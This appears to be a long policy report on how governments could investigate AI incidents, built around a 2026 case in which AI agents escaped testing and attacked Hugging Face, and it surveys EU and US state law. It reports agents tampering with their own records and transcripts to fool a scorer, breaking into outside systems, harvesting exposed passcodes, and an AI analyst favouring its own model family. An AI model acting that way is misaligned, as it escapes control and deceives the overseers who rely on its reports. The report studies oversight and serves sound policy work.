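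Even an investigator with all six powers cannot recover a record that nobody kept. The Commerce Department, one of the victims in the Microsoft case, wanted to examine what the hackers had done in its accounts, but Microsoft collected the necessary logs only for customers who paid for a premium service, which the department had not bought. Microsoft also kept its standard logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the date Microsoft announced.

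Wijk and colleagues found similar gaps. OpenAI's switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory on July 6 erased all the messages on the agents' earlier board. The company connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later, so an order to preserve evidence after that discovery would have come too late to save the messages. Some transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, partly because an agent's working environment had reset and wiped the recent record.

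Agents may also have altered the surviving records. By July 19, they had gained administrator access to the system that stored the main message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out.

Rules on keeping records have to be in place before an incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies keep a minimum set of logs for every customer at no extra charge. An AI law could likewise specify which records developers must keep and for how long. Someone also has to analyse the records. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because it had paid for premium logs and written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The Board heard that few organisations analysed those logs in detail.

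## How large must a team be, and could a government staff it?

Investigators who obtain every record still have to read and test them and question the people involved. Three people did this at OpenAI in six days on site. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts, a 13-member board investigated with more than 120 staff and help from about 400 NASA engineers. The board reported almost seven months after the accident.

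The table compares these two investigations with two permanent boards, the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB budget figure is from the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

| Investigation or body | People | Time | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review at OpenAI, 2026 | 3 | 6 days on site | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use | Wijk and colleagues |
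| Columbia board, 2003 | 13 members, over 120 staff, about 400 NASA engineers | Almost 7 months | $50 million set aside by Congress; the search for debris cost far more | The board's 2003 report; Congress's 2003 spending law |
| NTSB | About 400 employees | Aims for 12 to 24 months per case | About $140 million for all its work in fiscal 2024 | The NTSB; Congress's 2024 spending law |
| CSB | A few dozen employees | 2 years for Texas City, 6 for Deepwater Horizon | $14 million for all its work in fiscal 2026 | The CSB's reports; Congressional Research Service |

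An AI investigation can be expensive even if it needs few people. The NTSB handles at least 1,200 aviation cases a year, and its entire budget would come to less than $120,000 for each. The August reviewers used over three times that amount on computing alone, though a major crash investigation also costs far more than the NTSB's average.

### How the Columbia board became independent of NASA

NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the board within hours of the accident, under a plan the agency had drawn up after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired it. Under the first charter, NASA supplied the staff, and the board had 60 days to report to O'Keefe. Members of Congress objected that NASA was in effect investigating itself.

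At Gehman's request, O'Keefe rewrote the charter over the next few weeks. The board could now hire its own staff, take as long as it needed and publish without NASA's approval. Gehman also added members from outside government, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. He then asked NASA that managers who had worked on Columbia's last flight no longer support the investigation, and NASA agreed after some resistance.

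The board still relied on NASA for money and for most of its engineers. It was independent because it controlled its questions, staff and report, and it won that control after the investigation had begun. O'Keefe had a strong reason to grant it, because Congress could have set up its own commission. OpenAI faced no similar threat when the August reviewers asked it for more data.

### Does a larger team do better work?

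A small team can explain a technical failure well, as five NRC staff did at Davis-Besse. BP's Deepwater Horizon investigation had ten times as many people but left the deeper causes largely unexamined. Adding people does not help if investigators aren't allowed to examine those causes.

A large team helps when there are many separate tasks to do at once. The Columbia board had different groups for the wreckage, the flight data and NASA's management. It could also commission experiments. Video showed a piece of insulating foam hitting the shuttle's left wing during launch, but many engineers doubted that something so light could have done serious damage. In July 2003, an outside laboratory fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

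The foam test ended most of the argument about the physical cause. The board then spent much of its report explaining why NASA had grown used to foam strikes, and concluded that the agency's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. The nearest AI equivalent to the foam test is rerunning or retraining the model, as METR has proposed. This requires specialists and computing power that three people on a short visit do not have.

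A few more colleagues could have taken on the searches that the August reviewers left unfinished, but hundreds of people would be harder to justify. Investigators of an AI incident don't have to search for physical wreckage, and each extra person who sees the evidence could leak it.

### The reading problem

It might seem that a government could simply hire enough people to read everything. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI removed some of the detail about their length. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that the average was 5 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is 0.75 English words per token, and an adult reads roughly 250 words a minute. Then:

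1,300 × 5 million = 6.5 billion tokens

6.5 billion × 0.75 = about 4.9 billion words

4.9 billion ÷ 250 = about 19.5 million minutes, or 325,000 hours

The reading would take about 160 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. A hundred full-time readers would need more than a year and a half, and a single transcript would take one person over six weeks. If the transcripts averaged only 1 million tokens, the hundred readers would still need about four months. The work could take longer than these estimates, because people read code and server logs much more slowly than ordinary prose.

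OpenAI allowed the reviewers to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and at that rate a model could process all 6.5 billion tokens in about 16 minutes. The reviewers' analysis took much longer because it involved many passes and a lot of human checking.

Sampling is the other way to reduce the reading, and it works well for common behaviour. The reviewers picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. The standard margin of error for a sample of that size puts the true share between about 17% and 48%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the coordinator mattered.

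Rare behaviour is much harder to find by random sampling. Suppose five of the 1,300 agents considered alerting a human, which is within the range the reviewers reported. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have about a one in three chance of including at least one of them. Reading those 100 transcripts in full would take more than 12 person-years.

A government team would therefore have to let AI search everything, as the reviewers did, but have many more people check the results. Some of those people should read passages that the AI did not flag. If someone reads 300 of these passages, chosen at random, and finds no deception, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the unflagged passages contain any. At 2,000 words a passage, this takes one person about a week. Such a sample can show that deception wasn't widespread, but it can't rule it out, because the full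 set would contain around 2.4 million passages of that length and more than 20,000 deceptive ones could remain.

### Checking an AI analyst

The reviewers' main analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models under investigation, and its analysis tended to favor the agents it read about. A larger team would have time to measure this problem. Investigators could write 50 passages in which an agent conceals what it is doing, mix them into real transcripts and count how many the analyst reports. If it reports 45, it probably misses around a tenth of similar cases. It may miss more cases of real deception, which may be subtler than anything the investigators think to write.

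A second method has two analysts work separately. Suppose one finds 40 suspicious episodes, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second analyst found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all episodes, there are about 50 in total (30 divided by 0.6). The two lists together contain 46 different episodes, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way.

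The method assumes that the two analysts make unrelated mistakes. Two copies of the same model would probably overlook the same things, which would make the estimate too low. Models from different developers would be better, though they may also miss some of the same things. OpenAI would also object to sending its transcripts to a competitor. The team could instead run an openly available model on its own isolated computers, though that model would be somewhat less capable.

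Investigators could also test the AI analyst for favouritism by giving it the same transcript twice, labelled once as the work of its own model family and once as a rival's, and comparing the summaries. They should also require it to give the exact location of each piece of evidence, so that an ordinary program can confirm that the quoted text exists. This would catch invented evidence but not a misleading selection of real evidence, and people would still have to read the most important episodes themselves.

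A government team would also need permission to use a suitable model. The filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping hackers initially hindered the August analysis, until OpenAI let the reviewers use the model without them. Wijk and colleagues call this access crucial. An agency that had to ask the company under investigation for such access would still depend on that company's goodwill.

### A small board that keeps facing abolition

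The CSB did excellent work at Texas City on a small budget, but it never had enough people to investigate every serious chemical accident and had to choose among them. It was already overstretched when it took on Deepwater Horizon. In 2013 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who also audits the CSB, found that it was not finishing investigations on time and pointed to high turnover among its investigators. The CSB cleared its oldest cases by the end of 2023.

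The board's existence is also in doubt. President Trump's first administration tried to end its funding, and in 2025 his second proposed to have it "permanently cancelled" by the end of September 2026 (Borst, *Trump revives efforts to kill Chemical Safety Board*, 2025). The administration's budget office argued that the CSB duplicates the abilities of the EPA and OSHA, according to Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025). Their work does overlap somewhat, since all three deal with chemical accidents, but the EPA and OSHA are not well placed to investigate their own failures, such as OSHA's at Texas City.

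Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board open with $14 million for fiscal 2026, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* requests no money because the President's budget again proposes to eliminate its funding. An early version of the House spending bill provided $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. The version the committee reported in June restored the full $14 million.

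By late November 2026, Congress had still not settled the matter. Trump had signed a stopgap law on September 2 that funds federal agencies until December 11, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described talks on funding after that date as deadlocked and a government shutdown as increasingly possible.

The CSB has outlasted the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statute of its own. A statute makes a board harder to abolish, but it doesn't guarantee the board a budget. This matters for recruitment because a specialist with an offer from an AI company may not want to join a board that the President proposes to abolish every year.

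### The British and American institutes

Two government institutes already test advanced AI models, and either might supply investigators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the stronger of the two. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Those salaries are high for the British civil service but well below what leading AI companies pay.

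Companies decide how much AISI's experts can see. In April 2026, AISI found a way around OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI had the skill to check OpenAI's claim but no legal power to insist on it.

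AISI may also have a conflict of interest in some cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident that AISI reported on August 4, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's cybersecurity testing. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI deserves credit for publishing the incident, but somebody else should lead any full investigation of it.

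The American institute has much less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates CAISSI's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. It estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards.

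Both parties in Congress have shown interest in doing more. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know what the centre would need. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, he said the attack underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop.

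The centre also has a leadership problem that more money would not fix. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, but reversed the decision while he was joining. Transformer reported that Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, would take the job. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the replacement director resigned after a few months, that the centre has no permanent head, and that it has stopped publishing its safety research. If this is right, the centre is in no condition to run a major public investigation.

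The centre is also moving closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and report to the President's science adviser and his national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Companies might respond faster to an investigation team that close to the White House, but the team would find it harder to publish anything that embarrassed the administration. NIST also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's duties. An investigation board should not have to promote the industry it investigates, a conflict that did serious harm in offshore drilling.

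Pay is also a problem in the United States, where the ordinary federal scale ends just below $200,000 and a leading AI company may offer a researcher several times that. Congress could allow higher salaries for a few posts, or the government could hire outside evaluators by contract. Contracts are quicker to arrange, but the government needs some experts of its own to judge the contractors' work.

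### Who can keep a secret?

An investigation team would hold material worth stealing, such as access to unreleased models and details of how a company trains them. AI companies can reasonably ask whether outsiders would protect it. On August 31, 2026, five days after the OpenAI report came out, METR published a frank account of two of its own security incidents.

In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a fault in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its key to a developer's public models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR's staff did not notice because they were used to heavy usage and odd error messages (METR, 2026).

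In May, hackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to advanced models. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive material had got in by mistake. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR says it has no evidence that the attackers found it.

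METR believes that nobody got sensitive information in either case. It treated both as near misses, hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. The researcher in the March incident had no access to sensitive data, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage. But the incidents show that a capable evaluator can make basic mistakes, and a government team with more people and more secrets could make worse ones.

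Evidence is not necessarily safer if it stays with the company. Transformer cited a leak involving its Mythos model as a sign that Anthropic's security was inadequate, and OpenAI's agents took over some of OpenAI's systems. A sensible compromise is to leave the most sensitive material on the company's premises, in a locked environment that the investigators control. They would take away only what they needed for the report.

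Governments can also be too secretive. Officials might classify a report because it describes hacking methods or because it embarrasses them, and the public could not easily tell which. The NRC withheld almost all its decisions about whether to send a team from the public until its auditors objected. A law should therefore require investigators to publish their findings by a fixed date and explain in general terms anything they leave out.

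### An illustrative team for the July 2026 incident

The sketch below shows how a government team might have investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its numbers are illustrative, and no organisation has proposed them. It assumes that Congress had already given the team the legal powers it needed, and that the team started work on July 22, the day after OpenAI told the public.

| Role | First 30 days | Next eight months | Main work |
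|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 2 | 2 | Decide the scope and sign the findings |
| Evidence and security | 5 | 3 | Preserve models and records; control access |
| Transcript analysis | 10 | 6 | Direct AI searches, read samples and test the AI analysts |
| Model experiments | 4 | 8 | Rerun the models and study their training |
| Computer forensics | 5 | 3 | Reconstruct the break-ins from server records |
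| Interviews and management | 4 | 5 | Examine who approved the tests and who saw the alerts |
| Law and publication | 3 | 3 | Handle subpoenas, privilege and redactions |
| Total | 33 | 30 | |

About ten of the analysts and experimenters could come from METR, Redwood Research or similar organisations. The government would contract and pay them, and decide what they could publish. This would reduce but not remove the worry about future invitations that METR described in August, because evaluators would still want to work with OpenAI afterwards. Government employees should therefore lead each group and take responsibility for its conclusions. Anyone who had recently tested the models for OpenAI could give evidence but should not assess it.

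In the first week, the team would secure the main model and interview the staff who had been on call in June, before their memories faded and their accounts began to converge. Its factual report, due on August 21, would cover the events from May to July 19, which safeguards were running, and who knew what. Like the NTSB's preliminary reports, it would leave out causes. It would have appeared only five days before the August reviewers published, so its main benefit to the public would have been an independent account of OpenAI's decisions, including the one to let the June test continue.

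The report on causes would follow about eight months later. By then the researchers could have rerun the main model on other impossible tasks and, with luck, retrained a smaller model without the suspect training data. If they found an urgent problem, they could issue a recommendation at once. The final report might still conclude that nobody can say which part of the training mattered most.

The staff time adds up to about 23 person-years. If each person-year cost $400,000, including overheads, the total would be around $9 million, excluding computing costs. That is close to two-thirds of the CSB's annual budget. The American centre could not pay for it without giving up most of its other work, while AISI probably could.

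A government could employ about a dozen of the 33 people permanently and draw the rest from a roster of cleared specialists who had agreed to come at short notice, much as the NRC does for its largest teams. Between major cases, the permanent staff could investigate near misses, practise on old transcripts, and test their AI analysts before having to rely on them.

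## What can present law compel after an AI incident?

A law can require a company to report an incident without giving anyone the power to investigate it. The company might comply by sending a one-page statement to an agency that has no right to demand more. As of December 2026, American laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to report incidents. European Union law requires reporting and also gives regulators strong powers to examine models, but lawyers disagree about whether these provisions cover a model that a company is still testing.

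### What companies must report in the European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. It has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to the European Commission, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Under Article 55, developers must send the Commission's AI Office relevant information about a serious incident and possible remedies without undue delay.

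An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One badly injured person is therefore enough, but a near miss is not.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The code gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models.

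The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, almost three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that both companies had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The reports had not given her officials an overall picture, and the officials had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

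### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request a developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must give a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A request could presumably cover transcripts if the AI Office needed them to check whether a company had met its duties.

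Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if a company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated July 20, 2026, details the European Commission's powers. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. It can also ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. The developer may not impose limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. The August reviewers had none of these rights.

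The regulation's independence test could make it harder to appoint the organisations best qualified to help. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The rule does not automatically disqualify them, but if the Commission read it strictly, it would exclude many of the people who have done this work before. A more lenient reading would admit experts who might worry about losing future invitations from developers, a concern METR described in August. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

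The AI Office may also be considering longer-term access. It used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

The Commission can also act on what it learns. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, a law firm's guide to this part of the Act, lists the Article 93 power to request measures. The Commission can use this power to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

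The AI Office is closer to the NRC than to the NTSB because it writes to companies as their regulator and can penalise them. The articles that Mishcon de Reya lists cover monitoring, information, evaluations and remedies, but none is specifically about questioning employees or searching offices. The AI Office might therefore struggle to find out who knew about the June alert at OpenAI and why the test continued. The regulation protects business secrets and does not require the Commission to publish an account of what caused an incident.

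### Does the Act cover an unreleased model?

Most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If the research model falls outside the definition, OpenAI may have had no duty to report what the model did, and the AI Office may have no right to test it.

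A Commission official gave a different reading, according to Punto Informatico. The official said that the Commission would not apply the Act during testing but would apply it once a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts doubt this reading, and Punto Informatico expects it could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and AI companies.

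The official's reading makes practical sense, since an escaped model can do harm whether or not its developer meant to sell it. But the exclusion contains no obvious exception for models that escape. Even if the courts accept the official's view, the AI Office could investigate an unreleased model only after it escaped, so it could not inspect the model's sandbox beforehand.

The Commission may have a stronger case over the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the public can use that model and OpenAI could not easily call it a prototype. The AI Office could therefore ask about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, and much of the evidence about the two models is in the same records.

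### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. Mondaq gives August 29, which Huxiu describes as the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests. In one set, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In the other, it asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

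In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, says that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On November 6 the office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

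At that point, the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its earlier requests. Virkkunen told ECO that officials always begin by asking for information and could open investigations later. Nearly four months after the attack, the regulator with the strongest powers over AI models was still trying to count the incidents, whereas Wijk and colleagues had published a detailed account of one of them in August. The comparison is a little unfair, because the office gained its powers only that month and had dozens of companies to oversee, but those powers did not produce a quick investigation.

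### California's reporting law

California has had a law on advanced AI since the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It applies to models a company has not released, so it avoids the EU's main uncertainty. But it requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

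1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

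The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. There is a case for applying it, because agents falsified parts of some transcripts in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see, and that nothing in the attack made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's argument is probably stronger. Axios' *Scoop* also reports that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

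If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials must review the report, but the law gives them no specific power to demand transcripts, enter the company's premises or run the model.

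The public will not see the report either, because California exempts it from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with anonymous totals. If OpenAI did report the attack, the public might never learn that it had.

California has some indirect ways to find out more. Large developers must follow their own published safety plans and may not make materially misleading statements about them. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks these rules, for up to $1 million per violation, and could then seek documents through the court. The law also protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report serious dangers to the Attorney General. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the groups behind the July coalition letter, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state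 has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same four incident categories as California's law but sets a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and, as in California, is exempt from public records law.

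The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has two other provisions that could make the New York office more useful to investigators. It allows the office to consider rules requiring more information after a critical incident, and it makes large developers pay the office's running costs in proportion to their size. This funding should leave the office less exposed to the annual budget fights that have threatened the Chemical Safety Board, though its staff would still need the technical skill to use the information.

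*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law, which the governor signed on July 6, as the first in any state to make advanced AI developers hire independent auditors. Incident reporting starts on January 1, 2027, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to both the state emergency agency and the Attorney General.

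The annual audits start in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

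This gives an outsider a limited legal right to examine an AI company. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The state sees the report with the company's redactions. The auditor's task is to check whether the company followed its safety plan and met its other duties under that part of the law, not to explain an incident.

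An auditor might still uncover a bad decision like the one at OpenAI in June. The safety plan has to cover how the company responds to critical incidents and handles models that get around oversight. If staff ignored the plan when an alert arrived, the auditor should describe the lapse and the company's reasons for it. If the plan didn't cover such alerts in enough detail, the company could pass its audit and still have the same weakness.

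### The federal government

Congress has not passed a law that defines an AI incident, requires companies to report one, or sets out who should investigate it and for how long, according to Axios. The White House has a framework for overseeing the most powerful models but has not published it. Officials showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them photograph it, so participants had to rely on memory. That version contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Axios' sources also said it did not specify which models were covered or who in government would review them.

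AI companies' September accord with the White House is voluntary, so no official can use it to compel a company to hand over a transcript. If a company broke a public promise, a consumer protection agency might argue that the company had deceived its customers, but that would be an indirect way to find out why an AI agent misbehaved.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told federal agencies to improve their capacity to respond to AI incidents, but did not set up a full reporting system. Like Jeanmarie, they would make reports mandatory only for severe events. They argue that broad or vague rules could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm officials with poor reports.

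That warning is sensible, but the definitions in the state laws are so narrow that they probably miss a case in which hundreds of agents broke into another company. A narrow rule could still cover that case if it depended on what the agents did, such as leaving a sandbox and entering someone else's computers, rather than on how many people were hurt.

### The July attack under each law

The table applies each set of rules to the attack on Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the deadlines count from that day.

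| Rules | In force in July 2026? | Whom OpenAI had to tell, and when | Who could demand the transcripts | Who had to publish an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty to report, yes; enforcement from August 2 | The AI Office, without undue delay (July 25 under the voluntary code), if the Act covers the incident | The AI Office from August 2, if the Act applies | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services by August 4, if the attack met the definition | Nobody directly; the Attorney General could seek them by suing | Nobody |
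| New York, RAISE Act | No; from January 1, 2027 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No; reports from 2027, audits from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| White House framework and accord | No | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21, before any of the fixed deadlines in the table. It also published a technical report and let the August reviewers publish theirs. None of these rules required it to do so, and another company could have disclosed much less.

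Suppose OpenAI discovered a similar attack at noon on January 10, 2028, when all three state laws will apply. If the attack met the laws' shared definition, OpenAI would have to report it to New York and Illinois by noon on January 13, and to California by January 25. Each state would receive a short confidential statement. An Illinois auditor might later examine whether OpenAI had followed its safety plan, and the public could read a redacted version of the auditor's report. If the attack did not meet the definition, OpenAI would not have to file an incident report with any of the three states.

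### Incidents that companies don't find

The state deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its old cybersecurity tests, and it found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations, MeriTalk reports. Before that review, a reporting law would not have required Anthropic to report them.

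Outsiders sometimes find what a company has missed or not disclosed. In September, independent researchers called the Nightingale collective identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). On a high school teacher's chemistry site, agents made nearly 30 edits to leave each other links. The agents also collected passcodes that people had left exposed online and used them to download public crime statistics from an FBI site. The researchers thought these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents were allowed to use the web.

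None of this would come close to being a critical safety incident under the state laws, but it would have helped anyone looking for a wider pattern. California, New York and Illinois all provide a way for the public to report critical incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. This seems the wrong priority, because outsiders have often been the first to find these agents.

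### The official inquiries since July

American officials have therefore had to use general powers that Congress and the states created for other purposes. A letter like Senator Hawley's cannot compel a company to answer, but a Senate committee can issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath in public. Its staff could reveal OpenAI's decisions, much as the Coast Guard's hearings revealed companies' decisions after Deepwater Horizon. They are less likely to have the specialists or computing power to rerun a model.

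The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has long dealt with companies that failed to protect people's data. It would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions and described them truthfully. State attorneys general can usually make similar demands under their own consumer protection laws, and California's attorney general also enforces SB 53. Any of these authorities could obtain records that the August reviewers never saw, including staff messages about the June alert.

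But these agencies are looking for violations, and they often keep evidence confidential until they sue or settle. A settlement might require OpenAI to improve its safeguards but not to explain which part of its training led agents to attack. None of the inquiries had produced a public account of the attack by early November.

Other countries have less power to obtain the evidence. An Australian parliamentary hearing has taken up a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and Bot Mutiny lists access to a Medicare portal among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents within Australia, but they cannot easily compel engineers in California to testify or an American company to hand over records it keeps in the United States. An Australian investigation would therefore depend heavily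 on what OpenAI chose to provide.
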